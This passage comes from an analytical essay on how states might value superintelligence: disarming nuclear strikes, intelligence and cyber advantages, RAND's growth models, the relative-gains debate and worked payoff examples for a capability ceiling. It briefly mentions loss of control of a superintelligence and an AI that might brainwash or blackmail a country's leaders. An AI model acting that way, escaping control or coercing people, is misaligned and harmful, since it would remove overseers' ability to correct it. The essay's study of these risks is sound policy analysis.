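The remaining route is to stop the defender's leaders from ordering retaliation, or their forces from receiving the order. This would probably be the fastest route, and the one most likely to take weeks rather than years, because its main tools are software. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down older armed forces by hacking them, before the systems' owner had deployed any new weapons.

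Hacking alone would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Attackers would need to get into several protected networks unnoticed, and they could not test their malware on those networks without risking discovery. Even a successful attack would mostly give them time to destroy the weapons by other means.

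Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed "letters of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander to retaliate after Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Other states could copy these arrangements within a few years, but Goldstein and Salib warn that automating launches or giving more people the authority to order them would make an accidental or unauthorised one more likely.

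### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case for doubting that AI could make a disarming strike possible, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI, including superintelligence, is unlikely to provide either.

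The attack would be difficult partly because nobody could rehearse it. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together correctly the first time, against a defender whose arrangements are secret. An AI could simulate the attack, but only by making assumptions about those arrangements. Fearon doubts that it could calculate a reliable probability of success, and a government that acted on its estimate would be risking its own cities.

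The defender can also withhold information that the attacker needs. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI could predict the choice. A state can physically separate its nuclear systems from outside networks ("air-gapping") and encrypt its orders using printed tables of random codes. It can program missiles before launch so that they need no further signals. Each decoy it adds also makes the attacker's search harder. Fearon draws here on the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer.

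If the attacker's missile shield became good enough, the defender could, instead of relying on missiles, smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country along drug-trafficking routes, or hide them on the seabed or in distant orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, those carrying missiles could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

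Fearon concedes that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces for a time, and that restoring them could be expensive and dangerous. There is also no good defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Fearon regards that as far-fetched, and notes that a country facing it would have worse problems than losing its deterrent.

A cautious leader would hesitate to order a strike that could not be fully rehearsed, but that does not make the strike less likely to succeed. An attacker could also test part of the plan in peacetime, for example by tracking submarines for a year and checking its predictions whenever one returned to port. Smuggled bombs would be a powerful deterrent, but their discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent.

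Fearon and Pimpale seem to disagree mainly about speed. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and expects the attacker to overcome countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones. Fearon assumes that a worried state would have time to adapt. Two years is probably enough to add netting, decoys and patrols, but it is not enough to design and build a new class of submarine.

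Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that humans may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces than gorillas would be at predicting how humans might defeat them. Fearon's appeal to the laws of physics does not fully answer this, because a gorilla could not have foreseen a rifle even though rifles obey those laws.

The objection is a good reason not to put the probability close to zero, but it doesn't justify putting it close to one, because we don't know the limits of a superintelligence either. It is also stronger against some of Fearon's arguments than others. Humans could easily be wrong about which traces of a submarine a sensor might detect, but no one can predict a private coin toss without the necessary information. There is also some reason to study the routes that humans can already imagine. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic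 Advantage*, expects an early superintelligence to develop known technologies first, and points out that H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel.

### Five submarines at sea

A small calculation shows how reliable a strike would have to be. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

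1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

At 99% for each submarine, it is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05.

An attacker that was 95% sure of destroying any given submarine would still have nearly a one in four chance of facing retaliation. To cut that risk to 1%, it would need about a 99.8% chance of destroying each one. The defender could also send out more submarines. With ten at sea, the chance that at least one survived would be 40% if the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, and about 10% if it had a 99% chance.

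These results assume that the submarines' fates are independent, and a sensing breakthrough could easily break that assumption. Suppose a sensor network has a 95% chance of working, and the attacker finds and destroys all five submarines if it works and none if it fails. Each submarine still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 23% to 5%. Extra submarines of the same kind would not help, because the network would expose them too.

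The attacker's failures would be rarer but much worse. All five submarines would retaliate, with up to 1,000 warheads, whereas in the independent case usually only one would. The expected number of surviving submarines is 0.25 in both cases. A leader who could not tolerate even one surviving submarine would prefer this gamble, especially if peacetime tracking suggested that the network worked.

A defender is safer with several kinds of nuclear force, so that no single breakthrough could expose them all. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it would be more vulnerable to an undersea breakthrough than Russia, which also has mobile launchers and silos. The United States has no mobile launchers on land and its silos are in known places, so its second-strike force depends heavily on its submarines.

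### Turning the arguments into a range

An analyst can divide the claim into steps and give each one a low, middle and high probability, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers below are invented and apply to a state that has superintelligence while its rival does not.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead lasts until the attacker has deployed what it needs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
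| The strike then destroys nearly all submarines, launchers and silos before they can fire | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Defences then stop everything that is left, however the defender tries to deliver it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Disarming the rival (the three multiplied) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Fearon would presumably choose numbers near those in the low column, while Aschenbrenner would go above those in the high one. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together makes sense because the same leap in AI would make every step easier. The result runs from one in a thousand to more than one in four. This range is wide, but the evidence does not justify a narrower one. It should change with new evidence, so if a navy repeatedly tracked submerged submarines from space, the figures in the second row should rise.

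The range has a large effect on the value of superintelligence. An earlier example valued sole possession at +100. Suppose that it is worth this much only if the owner can disarm its rival, and that the military superiority it would otherwise have is worth 20. On the middle estimate, sole possession is worth

0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 20 ≈ 22.

It is worth about 20 on the low estimate and about 43 on the high estimate. The analyst must then do the same calculation for the AI that the ceiling permits. If permitted AI would give the state a 1% chance of disarming its rival, the ceiling would reduce the state's chance by only two percentage points from the middle estimate of 3%.

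### Acting on a mistaken belief

Leaders may act on the possibility of a disarming strike even if such a strike would never work. In another chapter of the same collection, by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it could do, than on what decision-makers believe about both. One danger is an overconfident attacker, but Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assurance that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely for similar reasons. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

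The defender's fear could do harm much earlier. Pimpale expects a government that doubts its deterrent to build more weapons, give its leaders less time to decide and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. It might also try to sabotage the AI project that frightened it. This fear is likely to be worst if AI improves too suddenly for the state to respond, or if one side cannot tell how far ahead the other is.

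An analyst should therefore estimate what the rival believes separately from what is true. Suppose a disarming strike has a 1% chance of working, but the rival's leaders think the chance is 20% and put their forces on higher alert. If this raised the chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance over ten years would rise from about 5% to nearly 10%. Without a ceiling, both countries would face that added risk even if neither could ever disarm the other. A ceiling would remove that risk only if the rival trusted the other side to comply and believed that the AI it still allowed could not disarm them.

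## Valuing intelligence, cyber and industrial advantages

A state with superintelligence could gain a great deal even if it could not disarm a nuclear rival. The earlier worked example assumed that ordinary military superiority was worth 20 points, which was most of the value of sole possession on the middle estimate. To estimate this value, an analyst can look at three likely sources of superiority: better intelligence about the rival, better cyber operations, and an economy that grows fast enough to outbuild the rival's.

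In each case the analyst needs to know how much of the gain could come from AI that the ceiling permits, how soon the rival would catch up, and whether the same technology helps the defender just as much. How long an advantage lasts can matter more than its initial size. Suppose an advantage is worth 10 points in its first year. If it loses half its value every year, it is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 points in total. If it takes five years to lose half its value, the total is about 77.

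### Intelligence dominance

Intelligence dominance means knowing far more about a rival's forces and intentions than the rival knows about one's own. A state could achieve it by reading the rival's communications, combining data from many sensors, forecasting the rival's moves and planning further ahead. The ability to find hidden nuclear weapons should be counted in the separate estimate for a disarming strike.

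The most valuable advantage would be a new mathematical method for breaking codes that the rival trusts. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI's growing skill in mathematics could threaten even the newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted messages for years and decrypt them once they have a method. A rival that changed its codes as soon as it suspected a break would therefore protect only its future messages, and a large organisation may need years to make the change.

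A model below superintelligence has already helped weaken a code of this newer kind. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that one of the company's researchers developed with the model Mythos Preview. The attack halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK is still a candidate in an American standards competition, so Anthropic could warn people before they came to depend on it. An intelligence agency that made the same discovery might have kept it secret and hoped its rival would adopt the scheme.

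A secretly broken code can also become unreadable again without warning. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read their messages again until December. A superintelligence might regain access much faster, but not after every change. If the sender encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses that key, no codebreaker can work out the contents. A government could protect its most important orders this way, though probably not the daily traffic of a whole army.

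AI might uncover some secrets without intercepting anything. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a system with enough knowledge of how leaders behave could approximate what they said in a closed meeting. Technical secrets are vulnerable because a rival can discover the same facts independently. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, secretly invented public-key cryptography years before outside researchers discovered it independently and published it. A superintelligence in a data centre might work out a secret weapon design in the same way, and the state that held the secret might never know.

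Forecasting and planning are harder to value. By early 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts, so a ceiling set just below superintelligence would leave that ability in place. Better planning could produce a more sudden advantage. For example, an army might move its supplies to a port that looks ideal, only to find its forces stranded eight decisions later. If the army's planner can see only six decisions ahead, an opponent that can see ten ahead could lure it into making that move.

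War is much less predictable than a board game, however. If a planner has a 90% chance of predicting each step correctly, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

At 99% for each step, the chance would be about 90%. Looking further ahead therefore helps only if the individual predictions are very good. An opponent can make them worse by hiding information or choosing at random.

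A high ceiling would probably allow most of the gains in translation, sensor data and routine forecasting. It would probably rule out much of what deep planning and new codebreaking mathematics could add, although the HAWK result suggests that permitted AI could do some of the codebreaking. Defenders can use AI to test their codes before adopting them. It is harder to see how a state could defend itself against a much better planner without a comparable one of its own.

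### Cyber operations in 2026

The evidence on cyber operations is more direct, because models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This is evidence of persistence and speed more than of a new kind of attack.

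Criminals and state-backed groups were using AI tools by the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined cheap AI models with software that security specialists had written to test defences. These tools search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness, and judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

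The NCSC's finding should not reassure a defence ministry too much, because it covers only the attacks the NCSC knew about, many of which used cheap models. A capable state would use better models, choose its targets carefully and try to avoid detection, so its operations are less likely to appear in the NCSC's evidence.

On 1 December the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). A day later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber test the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The test simulated the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, Digital Journal, 2026). The result is therefore better evidence that the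 models could steal designs from a defence contractor than that they could break into an isolated military command network.

Defenders also benefit from AI. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But Horne's colleague Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. One reason may be that defenders' mistakes do more harm. An attacker that tries the wrong password loses almost nothing, but a defensive system that wrongly shuts down an air force's radar network could have the same effect as a successful attack.

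A state must keep finding new software flaws to keep its advantage. If it has secretly found flaws in a rival's software, and the rival's AI fixes 10% of the remaining ones each month, half will be gone in less than seven months. At 30% a month, half will be gone in about two. The state can also lose a flaw by using it, because an attack gives the rival a chance to see how the attacker got in. Superintelligence might find new flaws faster than weaker AI could repair the old ones, but against a rival with a similar system, the advantage would probably be limited to networks that their owners cannot easily update.

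A high ceiling would preserve all the abilities that models showed in 2026. The state would give up only what superintelligence could add, such as reliable access to well-run networks that are cut off from the internet. The Sanders and Casar bill would make the United States give up much more, because it would ban systems that can hack into computers, and it would bind no other country.

Much of the benefit of entering a rival's network comes from the information inside it. The analyst should count that information under intelligence or cyber operations, but not both. Only the ability to disrupt or damage the rival's systems is a separate gain.

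### Growth and RAND's model of a lasting lead

Superintelligence could also give a state military power by making its economy grow faster. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and spend the same share of income on defence. If one grows by 10% a year and the other by 3%, the first country's defence budget will be nearly twice the second's after ten years and almost four times as large after twenty. Its forces will take longer to pull ahead, because both countries will still have the ships and missiles they bought earlier.

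RAND modeled two competing economies to test whether such a lead lasts. It calls a lead "decisive" if it reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. In the model, the leader starts with an outside advantage for 3 to 24 months. That advantage then fades, and the model tracks whether the gap between the economies closes or widens.

In the simplest version, computer hardware is plentiful and two gaps matter. The technology gap measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. Each affects the other:

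change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up by copying, or if the leader runs out of new places to use AI. β measures how much wide use improves the leader's AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

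A lead can become lasting in this version in two ways. One is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Here λx is positive, so the technology gap widens by itself. The other is what RAND calls a development flywheel. Both λ terms are negative, but use and improvement reinforce each other faster than copying closes the gaps:

β × ρ > λx × λz.

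In one of RAND's examples, both λ terms are −0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and because their product (0.81) is far greater than the product of the λ terms (0.04), the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. In an example more pessimistic for the leader, both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of β and ρ (0.005) is less than that of the λ terms (0.0625), so the two economies return to parity.

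If there are too few chips and data centres, the leader cannot use its AI as widely as it would like. A shortage slows the flywheel, but it can also help to make the lead permanent, because a richer country can afford to build more hardware. With μ for the effect of the income gap on hardware investment, and λh for what the hardware gap would do by itself, the lead grows if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

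This formula assumes that investment responds quickly to higher productivity. In another of RAND's examples, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, it would shrink, because 0.01 is less than 0.015, but slowly enough that much of it would remain after 20 years.

RAND ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values, and in 76% to 80% of them the lead reinforced itself. This share is not the probability of a lasting lead, because RAND drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which built an intelligence explosion into about 62% of the simulations. In more than half of the simulations without one, the lead eventually died out. Many of the self-reinforcing leads were modest. Where the income gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average about 30%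 richer than the follower after 20 years.

In the most extreme simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that rich could spend 10% of its income on AI hardware every year, which would be ten times the follower's entire national income. Of these simulations, 96% included an intelligence explosion. In nearly all the rest, the main cause was reinvestment in hardware.

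These results suggest that much of the growth advantage would remain under a high ceiling. RAND models AGI that can do any human job, which a ceiling just below superintelligence might allow. The flywheel and the reinvestment loop could then operate with permitted systems. An intelligence explosion, however, would soon take AI past the ceiling. A ban on automated AI research, which the draft treaty and the Sanders and Casar bill are both meant to impose in some form, would block the route to most of RAND's extreme outcomes but leave the slower routes open.

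The follower can also try to slow the leader. RAND tested a case in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its infrastructure. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only about 12% with one, and earlier action worked better.

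The model leaves out alliances and assumes that people can control AGI and deploy it reliably. RAND also does not claim that a decisive economic lead would let a country coerce others, and such a lead might not be enough to coerce a nuclear power. Growth is more likely to matter in a long conventional arms race, where the leader can replace losses and keep buying equipment after its rival runs short of money.

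### Do leads disappear or compound?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could easily get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, where a state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. If they are right, the leading country can dominate its rivals only if it prevents them from following closely.

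Theft makes a lead difficult to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale on which level 5 security can withstand top-priority operations by the best-equipped states. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could remove most of the lead at once if it had the skill to use them. It might also pay for ordinary access to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. If both methods failed, it could sabotage a data centre or even attack it with missiles.

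Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge an important counterargument, that more capable AI might discover more efficient ways to train its successor, which might then discover better ones still. If returns did not soon diminish, a small lead could become a large one. Pruet and colleagues add that AI abilities have tended to improve together, so the first developer to reach one important threshold may be the first to reach many.

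Stolen weights also do not come with the chips to run them. A leader with ten times as much computing capacity could run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would make scientific discovery decisively faster. Not all of this advantage would be due to superintelligence, because a ceiling that limited capability but not the number of chips would still let the leader run more copies of permitted AI.

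Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether one measures a lead in months or in progress. If theft keeps a rival only six months behind, the gap may not matter much at today's rate of research. But if AI makes research ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Both sides could therefore be right, because a lead of a few months could still be a large lead in capability.

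With a six-month lead, the leader could use a new codebreaking method or cyberweapon within days and keep the information it obtained even after the rival caught up. But it could not build a much larger navy in that time, even with AI that designed every ship. Theft is therefore likely to reduce the value of an industrial lead the most, unless the leader can keep its rival short of chips and factories for years.

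### Counting growth twice

Economic growth is the easiest gain to count twice. An adviser may count the whole increase in national income as civilian value, then add "economic dominance" as security value, although dominance is only another use of the same income. This can nearly double the total.

Suppose a country's income in some future year would be 100 with a ceiling and 150 without one, and that in either case it would spend 4% of its income on defence. Of the extra 50, it would spend 2 on defence and 48 on everything else. These invented numbers illustrate two ways to make the mistake.

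| Method | Extra civilian resources | Extra military resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all the growth under both headings | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Count all the growth as civilian, then add the defence spending | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Divide the growth between its uses | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The error in the second row is small in this example, but it grows with the share of income that the country spends on defence.

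A defence ministry might object that a rich country could turn its civilian factories over to weapons in a major war. That option has security value, but using it would take resources from civilians. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war in which the country would move 20 of the 48 civilian points into its armed forces. The expected transfer is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the expected split becomes 47 civilian and 3 military, and the total stays at 50.

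Growth also has military uses. The figures above measure resources, and a country might value a small increase in defence spending very highly if it prevented an invasion. The 3 points might buy a clear advantage at sea if the rival's economy stays the same size, but very little security if the rival grows just as quickly.

An analyst can also count the same growth a third time, in the probability of a successful disarming strike, which depends partly on whether the attacker can afford thousands of missile interceptors and the factories to build them. An analyst who includes those factories in that probability should leave them out of the value of industrial superiority.

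## Separating shared losses from gains at a rival's expense

Two countries whose economies grow equally fast both become richer, but neither becomes better able to defeat the other. A ceiling that held both economies back equally would therefore cost each of them income and leave the military balance roughly as it was. For every gain from superintelligence, an analyst can ask whether giving it up would hurt a state less if its rival gave it up too.

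When a country gives up a civilian gain, its rival giving up the same gain usually does not make up for the loss. Patients who go without a new drug get nothing back when the rival's patients go without it too. Military gains are more often positional, meaning that they come from being ahead of a rival, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If neither country learns to read the other's coded messages, each loses a source of intelligence but keeps its own secrets.

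A simple test is to imagine that both countries acquire the same thing on the same day. A new drug would leave both better off, so it is a shared gain. Equal skill at codebreaking would leave neither ahead. Sensors that exposed both sides' submarines would leave both worse off, so a ceiling that prevented them would spare both countries a loss.

The analyst should apply this test to a technology's effects, regardless of whether soldiers or civilians asked for it. Pruet and colleagues give several examples of civilian inventions that changed the balance of power. The marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude, also let European navies reach countries they couldn't reach before. Quinine, a malaria drug, helped European armies operate much further from home.

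### Five ways AI could shift the balance

CNAS proposes five ways AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Most could produce both shared gains and gains at the rival's expense. The last two columns of the table below are judgements. If a ceiling permits AGI, the analyst should count only what superintelligence would add beyond AGI.

| Mechanism | Shared part | Positional part |
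|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | Higher incomes and better medicine | The ability to outspend the rival, or to claim scarce resources before it does |
| Influence over the global information environment | Better translation and more reliable information | Winning over other countries' governments and publics at the rival's expense |
| New military capabilities | Fewer false alarms, and protection against terrorists | Nearly everything else |
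| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | A disaster for both | Very little |
| Downstream political effects | Unrest in both countries, for example over lost jobs | An advantage for the country that copes better |

Growth is mostly a shared gain, but its positional part could become very large. Aschenbrenner thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year, and that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf those of the countries behind. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Davidson, 2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without aggression or violations of international norms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a version of this in space, in which the first country to reach the resources of the Moon and the asteroids might come to dominate the others,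 leaving them much less secure but no poorer than they are today.

Military gains from superintelligence come almost entirely at a rival's expense, but they may be smaller than they look. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into power, which requires the AI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If an AI-designed weapon costs more than a conventional missile that does the same job, it gives its owner little advantage over a rival.

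Losing control of a superintelligence would harm the country that built it as well as its rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this risk with that of a hypersonic missile, whose owner has to fear only the enemy's response. A ceiling that prevented loss of control would therefore benefit both countries, and neither would give up an advantage to get that benefit.

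The two remaining mechanisms are harder to sort. If American AI persuades voters in a third country to favour the United States, China loses roughly what the United States gains. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects small groups to use AI for campaigns that spread distrust, which would make every government less able to act. Fearon says media changes are already having this effect without much help from AI, so a ceiling would probably remove only part of the problem. Political effects at home could harm both countries, and CNAS recommends that the United States prepare programmes to cushion them.

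### How much do states care about being ahead?

Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued over whether states care mostly about how much they gain themselves or about gaining more than their rivals. They call this the relative-gains debate. Joseph Grieco made the best-known case for the second view in 1988. He argued that because no world government protects states from one another, each has to worry that a partner will later use its gains against it. Grieco wrote, in a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), that a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state might refuse a deal that made it much richer if its partner would gain even more.

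Grieco expressed this as a formula. If V is what a state gets, W is what its partner gets, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them, the value of the deal to the state is

V − k × (W − V).

Lieshout tests the formula on a deal that gives the state 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which barely accepts. If k were 1, the deal would be worth −10 and the state would refuse. Lieshout argues that the formula is more favourable to cooperation than Grieco intended, because a state with a low k will accept quite unequal deals.

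Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what would happen without the deal. A state may dislike an alliance from which its ally gains more, but it will still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Likewise, a government that thinks the terms of a ceiling favour its rival should compare them with its prospects in a race, which may be much worse than its position today.

Grieco's formula does not explain why k should be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, offers an explanation that does not depend on what states want. In Powell's model, a state that gains more from a deal can use the difference to attack its partner later. If the attacker could win more from a war than it would lose, the partner has good reason to refuse the deal. Otherwise, the partner can safely accept, even though it gains less.

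Powell's result means that even an estimate of civilian value depends on nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, as Fearon expects, k should be low between nuclear powers, and China need not treat every rise in American incomes as a threat. But if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, force would become usable again, and even a gap in wealth would be alarming.

Setting k at zero would probably be a mistake, however secure the nuclear forces are. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), arms also influence how states settle their disputes. Two countries might never go to war over a fishing ground, but the one with the stronger navy could still expect a larger share of the fish.

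The number of states matters too. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) finds that a concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors, partly because a state that turns down good deals with one rival may fall behind all the others. In a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem instead of solving it, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a gap in gains. Snidal's two-state case may be the more relevant one for a ceiling, because the United States and China lead in AI and each mainly watches the other.

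*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) takes a more radical view, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains worth fighting over are relative. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, in which China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. The view seems right for land, because two countries cannot both own the same valley, but it does not work for a drug formula, which both can use without either having less of it.

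### A worked example

Suppose two states are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them will win. The numbers in this example are invented. Each state's expected outcome under a ceiling, including everything it gains from permitted AI, is set at 0. Compared with that, the winner gets 100 in civilian value and the loser gets 60, since the loser can buy or copy many of the new drugs and machines. In security, the winner gains 200 and the loser loses 200.

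At even odds, the civilian value that each state forgoes by accepting the ceiling is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80,

and the security value it forgoes is

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × (−200) = 0.

Each state gives up a chance of dominating the other, worth 100 points, and in exchange escapes an equal chance of being dominated. Nothing compensates for the civilian loss, because even the loser of the race would have been better off than under the ceiling.

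The table gives the results if one state has a 70% chance of winning. A negative number means that the ceiling makes the state more secure.

| Case | Civilian value forgone | Security value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Either state at even odds | 80 | 0 |
| Leader with a 70% chance | 88 | 80 |
| Rival with a 30% chance | 72 | −80 |

The leader gives up 168 points in total. The rival gives up 72 points of civilian value but avoids an expected security loss of 80, so it ends up 8 points better off. These totals treat a point of security as equal to a point of civilian value, which a real government might not do.

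The analyst can split any such payoff into a shared part and a positional part. The shared part is the average of what the winner and the loser get, and the positional part is half the difference between them. If p is a state's chance of winning, the value it forgoes is

shared part + (2p − 1) × positional part.

Here the civilian payoffs have a shared part of 80 and a positional part of 20, while the security payoffs have a shared part of 0 and a positional part of 200. If the leader's chance rose from 70% to 80%, its civilian loss would rise only from 88 to 92, but its security loss would go from 80 to 120. A ministry can therefore estimate the civilian loss fairly well without knowing who is ahead, but its estimate of the security loss depends almost entirely on who is ahead.

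Governments are quite likely to misjudge how a ceiling would affect their security. If both states believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each will think the ceiling would leave it with 80 fewer points of security. They cannot both be right, because their chances of winning cannot add up to 140%. An analyst with only one government's forecasts should at least ask what odds they imply for the other side.

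Grieco's formula can show what happens if states also care about the gap in civilian gains. With k at 1, winning is worth 100 + 40 = 140 in civilian terms and losing is worth 60 − 40 = 20. The average at even odds is still 80, but the leader in the example would forgo 104 instead of 88, and its rival 56 instead of 72. This adjustment is appropriate only if the state cares about the gap for its own sake, perhaps out of pride. If the state is worried that its rival will spend the extra income on weapons, the 200 points of security already include that worry.

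So far, defeat has cost exactly as much as victory gains. Many governments would fear defeat more, especially if they are fairly safe now and would have little use for domination. Suppose that defeat counts as −300 while victory is still worth 200. The ceiling then costs a state no security unless

p × 200 > (1 − p) × 300,

which means that p has to be above 0.6. At even odds the ceiling would make each state 50 points more secure, and both would be more secure whenever neither had more than a 60% chance of winning. A leader with a 70% chance would still forgo some security, but only 50 points instead of 80. If defeat counted as −600, a state would need a 75% chance, and even this leader would be safer with the ceiling.

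A chance of losing control makes the race worth less to both states. Suppose there is a 10% chance that neither state controls the superintelligence, and each has a 45% chance of controlling it. Each state's expected civilian gain falls from 80 points to 72. If losing control would mean a loss of 720 points for each state, the expected loss is also 72, and the race is worth nothing to either. With a larger loss or a higher chance of losing control, both would be better off under the ceiling, even before counting any fear of defeat.

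### A sure share or a chance of everything

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The average share is the same, but the gamble carries an 80% chance of getting nothing.

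Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion. Someone with an index of 0 cares only about the average outcome, and a higher index means more caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that used 1.4. With an index of 1.4, the value of holding a share x is −x^(−0.4), which rises steeply when x is small and slowly when x is large.

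Suppose that a government felt the same way about power, and that a race offered it an even chance of ending up with 90% or 10% of the power that the two states hold between them. The average is 50%. But

0.5 × 90^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.28 ≈ 24^(−0.4),

so the government would value the gamble no more than a certain share of about 24%. It would accept a ceiling that left it with well under half of the power. This is only an illustration, because the guidelines concern money, and a leader who wants a place in history may be much less cautious about power than a household is about its income.

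MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about a deal to share the results of a race, and only part of their argument applies to a ceiling. Shares of power always add up to 100%, so a state that prefers a sure share to a gamble has the same reason to like either agreement. But total wealth can grow, and they expect a well-managed intelligence explosion to increase it so much that a smaller share could be worth more than everything a country could win by fighting. A sharing deal would let both countries have that wealth, while a ceiling would postpone or prevent much of it. The prospect of such wealth is therefore a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to expect the civilian cost of a ceiling to be high.

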